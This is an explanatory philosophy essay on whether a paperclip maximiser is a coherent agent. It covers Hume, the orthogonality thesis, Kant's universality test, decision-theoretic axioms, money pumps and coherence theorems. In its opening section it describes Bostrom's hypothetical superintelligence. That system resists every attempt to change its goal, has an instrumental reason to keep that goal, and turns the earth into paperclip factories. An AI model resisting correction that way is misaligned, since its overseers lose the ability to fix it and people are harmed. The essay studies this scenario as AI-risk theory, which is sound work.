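# Can a single-minded maximiser be a coherent agent? Paperclip maximisers and the universality test for rational agency

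## What are a single-minded maximiser and a test of universality?

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial agent that ranks every possible outcome by the number of paperclips it contains. It is the standard example of a monomaniac agent, or single-minded maximiser, which does everything as a means to one final goal. Such an agent seems to meet the standards of decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, because its preferences are consistent. Philosophers in a tradition that begins with Immanuel Kant also require reasons for acting to be universal. Some of them conclude that an agent whose reasons are not universal is incoherent, or that it does not really act at all.

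The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early version of the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists every attempt to change that goal. If programmers built one by mistake, it would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The idea may be older. According to the *Paperclip maximizer* entry on the website GreaterWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first mentioned it on the mailing list of the extropians, a transhumanist group.

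The most exact definition is also Yudkowsky's. The agent, writes Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, takes whichever action it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips. Its utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent prefers it, multiplies paperclips by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Ten paperclips that last a minute count for as much as one that lasts ten minutes, and the billionth counts for as much as the first. Under uncertainty the agent weights each outcome by its probability and adds up:

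EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over its possible outcomes, and U is the paperclip count. Suppose one plan will certainly yield 1,000 paperclips, and another has a one-in-ten chance of yielding 20,000 and otherwise yields none. If all the paperclips last equally long, the second plan has an expected value of 2,000, so the maximiser chooses it.

Besides the single goal, the example includes accurate beliefs and competent planning. The agent need not be omniscient: Yudkowsky allows for a bounded maximiser that has evaluated only some of its options, provided that it always prefers the one among them that it expects to lead to the most paperclips. The definition doesn't require the agent to be conscious or to enjoy paperclips. The agent works out which action leads to more paperclips and takes it, without believing that paperclips are good. This matters here because an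 opponent might refute such a belief.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The maximiser may study physics, gather energy and be pleasant to people for years as means to its final goal, and it will drop any of these activities once they stop adding to the expected number of paperclips. It also has an instrumental reason to keep its final goal as it is. Bostrom argues that an agent whose top goal is X will not rationally turn itself into one that wants Y if it thinks the change would make X less likely. So "single-minded" means that all the agent's other goals serve one final goal, though its conduct could be as varied as a large company's.

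The dispute involves two standards for assessing an agent, formal consistency and substantive rationality. Preferences are formally consistent if they satisfy the axioms of decision theory, whatever they are preferences for. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea fails this standard. Substantive rationality also depends on what the agent wants. A critic who finds it absurd to care only about paperclips is appealing to substantive rationality, and the objection applies even if the agent's preferences are formally consistent.

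### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* makes the classic case against judging ends by reason. Hume argued first that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up accounts only to pay a debt or go to market, and learning that one thing causes another doesn't interest someone who is indifferent to both. The impulse to act has to come from a passion, Hume's word for desires and emotions, and we use reason to find a way to satisfy it. This is why Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

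Hume also argued that reason cannot condemn a passion in itself, because a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent the world and so cannot get it wrong. Being angry is no more a claim about the world than being thirsty or more than five feet tall. He allowed that a passion could be called unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that are insufficient for the end. Even then, strictly speaking, the judgement is at fault, not the passion. Someone who makes neither mistake can prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without being unreasonable.

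The paperclip maximiser is assumed to have accurate beliefs and to plan competently, so its desires don't rest on imaginary objects and it doesn't choose means insufficient for its ends. Since a strict Humean recognises only these two kinds of failure as unreasonable, they have no grounds for calling the maximiser unreasonable.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned a similar separation into a claim about which minds are possible. This claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that a mind could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, not rationality in any richer sense. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) ties the thesis directly to Hume: a highly intelligent system need not realise that making paperclips is a dumb goal and pursue art or human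 happiness instead.

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory of motivation. Hume's theory does help the thesis by blocking one objection, that enough intelligence would bring certain beliefs with it and that those beliefs would produce certain motives. But the thesis could still be true if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motives its beliefs produce. High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs at all. Or someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

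The hedge "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complex motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) reads the hedge as meaning that the thesis describes what one should typically expect, and distinguishes two versions of it. On the strong version, more or less any pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in every environment; on the weak version, each such pairing is possible in at least one environment. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, uses the same labels for a different contrast. His weak form is that at least one possible agent design pursues paperclips. His strong form adds that such an agent needs no special twist or defect, and that its task is no harder than working out how to get paperclips. On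 either account, the thesis is about which agents could exist and does not imply that their goals are as good as any others.

### Kant's test

Kant denied that reason only serves ends that come from outside it. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he derived a single supreme requirement, the categorical imperative, from the bare idea of a command that binds unconditionally. Its first formulation, the formula of universal law, requires a person to act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle an agent acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* divides it into three parts: what the agent will do, in which circumstances, and for what end.

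Kant's best-known illustration is the lying promise. Someone needs money and knows that they won't be able to repay it, but also that nobody will lend to them without a firm promise. Their maxim is to borrow money whenever they believe they are short of it, and to promise to pay it back although they know they never will. To test the maxim, we imagine it as a law of nature, so that everyone in such need makes the same false promise, and ask whether we can conceive of acting on the maxim in that world. Kant thought we can't, because the borrower's plan needs a lender who believes the promise, and in that world everyone would laugh at such promises as empty pretence. We would have to imagine a world that both has and lacks a practice of taking people at their word. This is a contradiction in conception, which means that nobody can even think of the maxim as a universal law without contradiction.

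The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the maxim alone is not self-contradictory. A liar can have orderly preferences and a plan that works. The contradiction appears only when one combines the maxim with its universal version, so an agent might be fully consistent in the formal sense and still fail Kant's test.

In a contradiction in the will, by contrast, the agent can conceive of a world in which its maxim is a universal law but cannot will that world, because the law would defeat something the agent already wills. Kant thought a maxim of never helping others led to this kind of contradiction, since anyone may one day need help. The argument requires a premise about what the agent wills. For human beings, Kant's premise was that they all will their own happiness by natural necessity. That premise does not hold for an agent that wills only paperclips, so anyone who wants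 to show a contradiction in its will must find another.

### Universal across what?

In her 1992 lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard defends a Kantian view on which a free will must have a law. She argues that any law is universal, but that this leaves open what the law ranges over. If the law is to act on the desire of the moment, the agent behaves like a "wanton", a term Korsgaard borrows from Harry Frankfurt. If it covers the interests of the agent's whole life, the agent is some sort of egoist. Only a law that ranges over every rational being is the moral law, and Korsgaard says the argument needs another step to establish that law.

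Most people associate Kant with universality across agents, the idea that if a consideration justifies my doing something, it justifies the same act for anyone to whom it applies. The weaker version requires that I grant others the reasons I claim for myself. The stronger version, which Kant uses in his example of the lying promise, requires that my plan still make sense if everyone with those reasons acts on them.

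Universality across occasions concerns one agent's choices over time. If a tool's being broken is a reason to mend it today, it is also a reason tomorrow, unless something relevant has changed. Kant touches on this when he remarks that people who break a duty allow themselves an exception "only for this once". Even an agent alone in the universe could pass or fail this test. Failing is harder than it looks, because, as Korsgaard points out, even a person who follows each desire as it comes must be treating the desire of the moment as a reason, which is already a principle. To fail, an agent would have to choose on a reason that it took to hold for only one occasion, which Korsgaard calls particularistic willing.

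Universality across subjects of thought concerns the range of subjects an agent's thinking covers, including whether it covers the agent's own goals. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) contrast general intelligence with merely instrumental intelligence. They argue that the prediction of superintelligence needs the general notion, that the orthogonality thesis needs the instrumental one, and that the two claims therefore cannot both be premises in one argument for existential risk. A mind superior in virtually all domains would be superior at ethical reasoning too.

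An agent can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, an egoist may apply one rule to every choice in their life but not extend it to anyone else. A mind might also reason expertly about ethics, including the ethics of its own goals, without acting on its conclusions.

### The argument against the maximiser

With the terms in place, the case against the paperclip maximiser runs as follows.

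1. Agents act on reasons. Behaviour that no reasons explain is not action.
2. Reasons are universal.
3. The maximiser's reasons cannot be universal.
4. So the maximiser is incoherent, or it is no agent.

The modern model for this argument is *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019), which concludes that unethical behaviour is not action at all. Its examples are lies and broken agreements, not paperclips. The argument is valid only if "universal" has the same sense in lines 2 and 3. The conclusion does not follow if a critic establishes that reasons must hold across occasions but then shows only that the maximiser's reasons do not extend to other agents.

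Hooker and Kim defend the first premise by contrasting a hiccup, which has causes but no reasons, with holding one's breath to stop it. Korsgaard defends it for reflective minds: a creature that can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it needs a reason before it can act. On Korsgaard's account, a lower animal does not have this problem because its desires are its will. Yudkowsky in effect denies that the premise fits the maximiser. On what Yudkowsky calls the deeper view, the agent consists entirely of questions of fact, such as how many paperclips would follow from a given action, and it never asks whether anything is justified. A Kantian can reply that such a system is not an agent, which is one half of the conclusion.

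Humeans are likely to reject the second premise, at least when it means universality across agents. If reasons depend on desires, a desire for paperclips gives a reason only to the agent who has it. A Kantian may answer that this reason is still universal, since it holds for anyone with the same desire. That answer saves line 2 by weakening it, and the two sides then disagree about line 3 instead.

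The maximiser's defenders have two replies. The first is that the agent seems thoroughly lawful across occasions, since by definition it applies one rule to every choice it makes. The second is that universality across agents depends a lot on how one words the goal. "That there be as many paperclips as possible" is agent-neutral because it is the same goal whoever holds it, and others who pursued it would be helping. "That my goal be served" is agent-relative because it names a different goal for each holder, so others who acted on it could be rivals. Bostrom's 2003 agent wants to manufacture paperclips, while Yudkowsky's wants them to exist, whoever makes them. A Kantian defending the third premise has to say which agent is being judged and what its maxim permits it to do to everyone else in pursuit of its end.

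If "universal" means covering all subjects of thought, the third premise is that the maximiser's reasoning does not extend to its own goal. Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligent maximiser must be capable of ethical reasoning far beyond the human level, but still holds that something like the paperclip catastrophe could happen. Müller and Cannon think that this combination relies on two different meanings of "intelligence".

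## Does a single-minded maximiser meet the consistency requirements of decision theory?

The standard test of formal consistency comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 set out four axioms for preferences between lotteries. A lottery is an option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one possible outcome. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), A ≼ B means the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ~ B means it is indifferent between them, and {pA, (1−p)C} is a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

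| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | A ≼ B or B ≼ A |
| Transitivity | If B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. | If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B |
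| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not reverse a preference. | If A ≼ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C} for every C and every p |

The paperclip maximiser ranks lotteries by the number of paperclips it expects from them. If N(A) is the number it expects from lottery A, and we assume for simplicity that all paperclips last equally long, then A ≼ B exactly when N(A) ≤ N(B). The agent would therefore choose an even chance of 250 paperclips or none over 100 for certain, because the gamble yields 0.5 × 250 + 0.5 × 0 = 125 on average.

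Completeness and transitivity hold because N assigns every lottery a number. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and if 100 ≤ 125 and 125 ≤ 250, then 100 ≤ 250. For continuity, let A, B and C be 0, 100 and 250 paperclips. The axiom requires a probability p for which the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Here p = 0.6 works, since 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 250 = 100. In general p = (N(C) − N(B)) / (N(C) − N(A)), and if A and C have the same expected yield, any p works.

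To check independence, suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets 1,000 paperclips or the option it picked. The certain 100 becomes a lottery worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 550, and the gamble becomes one worth 562.5. The agent still prefers the gamble because the coin toss halves both original values and adds 500 to each.

Many people are less consistent than the maximiser. In a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s, a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize. People first choose between a certain $2,400 and a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many of the same people choose the $2,500. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each choice those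 tickets pay the same under both options, so by independence they should make no difference. If the prizes were paperclips, the maximiser would take the riskier option both times, because it yields more paperclips on average (2,409 against 2,400 in the first choice, and 825 against 816 in the second).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The harder part of the proof constructs u from preferences alone. We don't need that part to show that the maximiser satisfies the axioms, because it already has a utility function, and the arithmetic above applies to any agent that ranks lotteries by their average value on a fixed scale.

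The utility scale could just as well count cured patients or blades of grass. A high utility number does not mean that the outcome is good or that the agent feels strongly about it. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so an agent that counted in boxes of a hundred, or added a million to every total, would make the same choices. The axioms do not address whether consistent values can still be irrational because of their content, a question that examples by John Rawls and Sharon Street raise.

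### Money pumps

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent that violates them can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) illustrates this with a new professor offered three contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the more prestigious post pays only a little less, but prefers C to A because C pays so much more. The dean hands over A and then, for a $20 bribe each time, swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A. The professor approves of every swap but ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can then repeat the cycle.

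An obvious objection is that, if the professor knows the whole series of offers in advance, they can reason backwards from the last one. They would pay to swap B for A at the end, so accepting B means ending up with A minus the bribes, which is worse than C. They therefore stop at C, and the money pump fails.

Gustafsson accepts the objection and builds a money pump that works on people with foresight. The victim holds A and gets up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing. The first is to pay a small fee and keep A, the second is to take B, and the third is to take C. They would accept the third offer, since they prefer C to A. Knowing this, they would treat the second offer as a choice between B and C, and would take B. The first offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and A minus the fee. If the fee is small enough, they prefer A minus the fee, so they pay, although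 they could have kept A for free by turning down all three offers. Each step is reasonable given the preferences, so Gustafsson blames the preferences.

Nobody can money-pump the paperclip maximiser. A cycle would require N(A) > N(B) > N(C) > N(A), and no number is greater than itself. Suppose an exploiter charges one paperclip for every swap. The agent agrees to a swap only if it expects to have more paperclips after the fee, so no series of swaps it agrees to can bring it back to where it started with fewer. Someone who knows more than the agent could still cheat it, for instance by selling it a box they know is empty. Gustafsson doesn't count such losses as a sign of irrationality, and requires that the victim of a money pump know in advance every offer they will face.

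### A gamble with infinite expected value

The maximiser does run into trouble when a gamble has infinitely many possible prizes. Imagine that someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays 2 paperclips if this happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The agent wins 2^k paperclips with probability 2^−k, so each possible prize adds exactly one paperclip to the expected value:

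½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

This is the St Petersburg game, a puzzle from eighteenth-century probability theory. G is a ticket to play it. The maximiser would give up any finite number of paperclips for G, even though G yields only two paperclips half the time.

Continuity now fails. Let A be no paperclips, B a certain 100 paperclips, and C the ticket G. The axiom requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But no mixture has an expected value of 100, because the value is infinite if there is any chance of G and zero if there is none.

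An agent that looks only at expected value also fails to prefer a ticket that yields one paperclip more than G however the coin lands. That ticket is plainly better, but both have infinite expected value, so the agent is indifferent between them. A trader can exploit this. Once the coin has landed and the agent has won, say, 1,024 paperclips, it will gladly trade them, plus one more, for a fresh ticket. It would do the same whatever it had won, so it is certain to lose a paperclip by replacing one ticket with another just like it. Foresight doesn't prevent this, because in advance the agent values an infinite expectation and an infinite expectation minus one equally.

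None of this contradicts the theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia states for prospects with finitely many outcomes. Gustafsson also considers only such prospects. A physical limit on the number of paperclips would impose the same restriction on the maximiser, but only if the agent were completely certain of the limit. If no prize can exceed 2^200 paperclips, a number with 61 digits, then G is worth just 201 paperclips. If the agent gives even a one-in-a-trillion chance to a physics without a limit, the expected value is infinite again.

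The usual fix is a bounded utility function, which rises with every paperclip but never exceeds a fixed limit. One example is u(n) = n / (n + 1,000), which is 0 for no paperclips, ½ for a thousand, and always below 1. No lottery can then have an expected utility above 1, so G gets a finite value and all four axioms hold again. The agent is still single-minded because it cares only about paperclips and always prefers more of them to fewer.

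However, the agent no longer maximises the expected number of paperclips, because the billionth paperclip counts for almost nothing compared with the first. With the function above, it prefers a certain million paperclips to a 99.9% chance of a billion, because a million already takes it 99.9% of the way to the ceiling. The agent's choices also depend on the number in the formula. If we replace 1,000 with 100, the agent turns down the even chance of 250 paperclips and takes the certain 100. The goal of having many paperclips doesn't determine which number is right, so whoever designs the agent also has to choose its attitude to risk.

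A different repair is to ignore very small probabilities, an idea that goes back to the eighteenth century. If the maximiser treated every chance below one in a million as zero, only the first 19 prizes would count and G would be worth 19 paperclips. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, objects to such rules in the moral case because they make us indifferent between a tiny risk of killing one person and an equally tiny risk of killing a billion. The maximiser would also be indifferent between a negligible chance of one paperclip and the same chance of a billion, which is odd for an agent that wants as many as possible.

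Continuity is the axiom with the weakest defence. Gustafsson offers money pumps for the other three but finds only an argument that is "almost" a money pump for continuity. Some people also reject continuity because they think no chance of winning $10 is worth any risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. A defender of the maximiser could accept a bounded function and keep all four axioms, or keep the linear count and argue that reason doesn't require continuity. If they kept the linear count, they would still have to explain why an agent that loves paperclips doesn't care whether it gets one more in every possible case.

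### Must every capable agent become a maximiser?

A paperclip maximiser's consistency does not imply that every capable agent must resemble one, but writers on AI safety have often argued for both claims. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) reconstructs their argument for the second claim from two premises. The first is that certain theorems prove that an agent which cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in one respect the agent cares about and better in none. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The argument concludes that such agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

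One could accept the conclusion but deny that it tells us much. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Given a complete description of what an agent would do after every possible history of the world, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to each action that matches the description and 0 to every other action. The agent then gets the maximum utility at every step. This works even for a robot that only twitches. Shah adds that the robot could be intelligent, if it contained an accurate model of the world that had no influence on its movements.

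The trick depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is a whole history, including what the agent did, then even the professor's behaviour looks consistent, since they may like histories in which they swap contracts and pay bribes. Gustafsson discusses a similar defence, in which the victim distinguishes between having A minus a fee and having A minus a fee when they could have kept A. Gustafsson notes that if people may draw such distinctions freely, no sequence of choices is irrational, and answers that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This blocks the defence, but the test is then no longer purely formal, because we need a view about which differences it is rational to care about.

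The paperclip maximiser is consistent about numbers of paperclips, while the twitching robot is consistent only about a utility function that someone wrote to fit its behaviour. Shah disputes the inference from intelligence to goals, but thinks that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would mostly behave in a goal-directed way, because such functions have to be fairly simple. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the arguments do give a reason to expect advanced AI to move towards consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. Grace's thesis could be true even though Shah's construction is valid, because a force in that direction doesn't require every capable agent to end up there.

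Thornley attacks the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links satisfying its axioms to being representable as an expected utility maximiser, and dominated strategies appear nowhere in it. Showing that agents who violate the axioms are exposed to losses requires money pumps, which rest on assumptions that can be false. Thornley concentrates on completeness, partly because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume it.

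An agent may have no preference between two things because it is indifferent or because it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. If it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, it will prefer either pot once a dollar is added to it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, even if it always picks something when it has to.

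The simplest money pump against an agent with preferential gaps starts with the agent holding the egg. It may swap the egg for the album, because it doesn't prefer the egg. It may then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, because it doesn't prefer the album. If it makes both trades, it loses a dollar. But its preferences don't require either trade, and Thornley describes a policy that prevents the loss. Under this policy, the agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down, so it won't accept the egg minus a dollar after giving up the egg. Thornley argues that an agent can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference if it knows the offers in advance, reasons backwards and has transitive strict preferences.

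Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump forces nothing and designs another that does. The agent holds the egg and receives up to four offers, any of which ends the dealing if it accepts:

1. the egg minus one dollar
2. the egg minus two dollars
3. the album
4. the album minus one dollar

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps the egg. At the fourth offer it might accept or refuse. Refusing the third is therefore risky, because the agent could end up with the album minus a dollar and could not get anything it prefers to the album. So it would accept the third. At the second offer it would then be choosing between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and again it might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a loss of two dollars and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg minus one dollar, so a cautious agent pays the dollar at the first offer.

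Thornley's policy protects the agent here too. The agent will not take the egg minus two dollars after refusing the egg minus one, or the album minus a dollar after refusing the album. It can therefore safely refuse the first offer, and will finish with either the egg or the album. Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether an agent may choose in this way. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open should guide a choice, and so treats an option already given up as a sunk cost, whereas Thornley's agent also considers the options it has turned down.

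The two arguments also differ in subject, since Gustafsson's is about what rationality requires and Thornley's is about what advanced AI systems will be like. Even if Gustafsson is right that a perfectly rational agent would ignore the past, an engineer could build an agent that remembers what it has refused, and that agent would not lose money. Thornley therefore has the stronger argument about what AI systems will be like.

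Barrington describes a capable agent that breaks independence instead. It has absolute constraints, such as a duty not to kill, which no amount of value can outweigh. So that it can act in a risky world, it rounds small expected violations of duty to zero and then chooses by expected value. Suppose that Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, points a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is the first, pulling the trigger would kill Amber, but not pulling it would lead to many deaths. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger would only frighten Amber. If Ronnie knew the first chamber was loaded, the duty would forbid pulling the trigger, and if Ronnie knew it was another, there would be no point in frightening Amber. So it seems that Ronnie should not pull the trigger in either case. But Ronnie doesn't know which chamber is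 loaded, and if a one-in-a-hundred risk of killing rounds to zero, the chance of preventing many deaths favours pulling. Barrington argues that such an agent would still not be behaving irrationally, and that its environment would not push it towards maximising expected value.

The maximiser's own consistency doesn't depend on any of this. Its preferences are complete because it measures every option on a single scale, so it can compare any two, provided that it is clear what counts as a paperclip.

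### One goal, many goals and changing goals

It may seem that the maximiser passes only because it is so simple, or on the contrary that its single goal is what is wrong with it. Yudkowsky rejects both thoughts. In Yudkowsky's view, a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, leads to the same results as one that wants only paperclips, and the example has a single goal just to keep it short. The mathematics supports this. An agent that values a staple at two paperclips has the utility function

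u = paperclips + 2 × staples

This is a single function, and an agent that maximises it satisfies the axioms in the same way. It will choose 60 staples over 100 paperclips, because the function assigns the staples a value of 120 and the paperclips a value of 100. The axioms therefore don't support the claim that having only one final goal is itself incoherent.

In practice, an agent with one goal can satisfy decision theory's completeness axiom more easily than an agent with several. The agent with several goals needs an exchange rate between every pair of them, at every level. People often seem to lack such rates, as with the egg and the album.

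Critics of Yudkowsky's point reply that "monomaniacal" should refer to values that never change with the situation, not to the number of goals. DragonGod (2023), in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a post labelled low-confidence speculation, argues that intelligent systems in the real world have values that influence decisions in some contexts and not in others, rather than one fixed utility function that they maximise. The evidence comes mostly from animals. Fear, play and friendship presumably evolved because they helped mammals survive and reproduce, yet mammals now value them for their own sake, and no single fixed goal predicts what mammals do. DragonGod expects future AI systems to be similar, because they too are produced by selection rather than explicit design.

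We can still describe the agent with a fixed utility function if we make the context part of the outcome. An agent that wants paperclips in the factory and staples in the office has constant preferences about paperclips-in-the-factory and staples-in-the-office. But this is Shah's trick again, and it removes most of the theory's predictions. Money-pump arguments don't settle the issue either, since Gustafsson assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout the trades.

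Commenters on DragonGod's post objected that even if training doesn't produce fixed-goal agents, humans or other agents with changeable values might deliberately design one, for example by placing a capable mind inside a loop that evaluates plans against one goal. DragonGod answered that nobody yet knows how to build sophisticated intelligent systems by design. They disagree about how likely a paperclip maximiser is, and neither side claims that one would be inconsistent.

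Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), tested how far existing language models meet these standards by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitting a utility function to the answers. The function fitted larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, and the value they placed on lotteries was closer to the expected utility of the prizes. But if a model must pick one of two outcomes, a single round of choices cannot separate indifference from a preferential gap, the distinction Thornley draws. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that the cultural preferences models express are unstable across different ways of presenting the same question. A model may thus have orderly preferences under one format and different ones under another, whereas the paperclip maximiser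 would rank the outcomes by their paperclips under any format.

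## Can consistent values still be irrational because of what they are?

The axioms of decision theory permit an agent to want anything, as long as its preferences are consistent. Some philosophers think rationality requires more than consistency, and not all of them base this on the idea that reasons must be universal.

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, discusses people who subordinate all their other aims to a single "dominant end". Such an end is attractive partly because it settles every choice. Rawls's example is Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who taught that we should prefer health to sickness, or wealth to poverty, only as a way of serving God. Rawls conceded that subordinating all our aims to one doesn't strictly violate the principles of rational choice, or at least not the simple ones, such as taking the most effective means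 and preferring the plan most likely to succeed. But he wrote that it still strikes us as "irrational, or more likely as mad".

Rawls's explanation was that human beings have many different aims, so someone disfigures the self by putting all of it at the service of one. He also thought that some dominant ends look more reasonable than they are because they are vague. Serving God can include most of ordinary morality, but the fanaticism is obvious when the end is wealth or political power, and paperclips are at least as specific an end as wealth.

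This explanation doesn't fit the paperclip maximiser well, though. A person who gives up friendship and music for money loses things they cared about, but the maximiser has only ever cared about paperclips, so it has no other final goals to sacrifice.

Elsewhere in the book Rawls describes someone closer to it. An intelligent man makes a living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but his only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Rawls says we would first look for another explanation, such as that the man is neurotic and counts grass to avoid other people. But if he really enjoys this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, then a rational plan for his life will centre on counting grass, and that is his good. Rawls accepts this because he defines a person's good by the plan that would be rational for that person, without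 restricting what the plan contains. Rawls's separate principles of justice still limit what the man may do to other people.

### Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit thought that the content of a preference could make it irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a man who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. No false belief explains this. He knows that the agony will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer it, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. Parfit concludes that the man is irrational, because the fact that the agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

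Parfit's example challenges Hume. If the man is irrational although he makes no mistake about facts or means, Hume's list of unreasonable desires is too short. In the debate about AI, the forum post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses the same example to cast doubt on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom can easily answer that his thesis is only about skill at prediction and planning, and Parfit's man may still be very good at both.

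According to *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, the preference in Parfit's example is irrational because it makes arbitrary distinctions. The man minds pain on six days of the week but not equally bad pain on the seventh. The maximiser doesn't have this fault, because it is indifferent to pain on every day, except where pain affects the number of paperclips. To use Parfit's example against the maximiser, a critic has to find some other arbitrary distinction, such as the one between paperclips and staples.

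In Parfit's original story, however, the man cares about his pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. Suppose he is due for a mildly painful operation on Wednesday. On Monday he pays $20 to replace it with an agonising one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he pays another $20 to change back, which leaves him $40 poorer with his original appointment. A follower of Hume could blame the change in his preferences rather than their content. The maximiser ranks outcomes the same way every day, so nobody can exploit it like this.

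Sharon Street discusses this case in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that an agent's reasons depend on the values it starts with, and that nothing about valuing as such determines what those values must be. She calls people like Parfit's man "ideally coherent eccentrics", and replies to Parfit that the charge of irrationality becomes less convincing once we describe such a person's psychology in full. Richard Chappell describes her argument in another post on the same blog, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

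Street says that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves work against each other. The Monday self plans to make the Tuesday self suffer, and the Tuesday self tries to undo the plan. It is almost as if a different agent took over the body once a week, so the conflict looks more like one between two people than a flaw in one person's reasoning.

The alternative is a man whose indifference lasts through Tuesday itself. Street calls him Indy and supposes that a bizarre evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he feels pain but is detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might be from the pain of hot coals. It seems sensible for Indy to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

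Chappell objects that Indy's case is different from indifference to suffering on Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. So he may just prefer to have pain when it won't make him suffer, a preference many people would share. To test which motive Indy has, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, with brainwashing to make him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he picks Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

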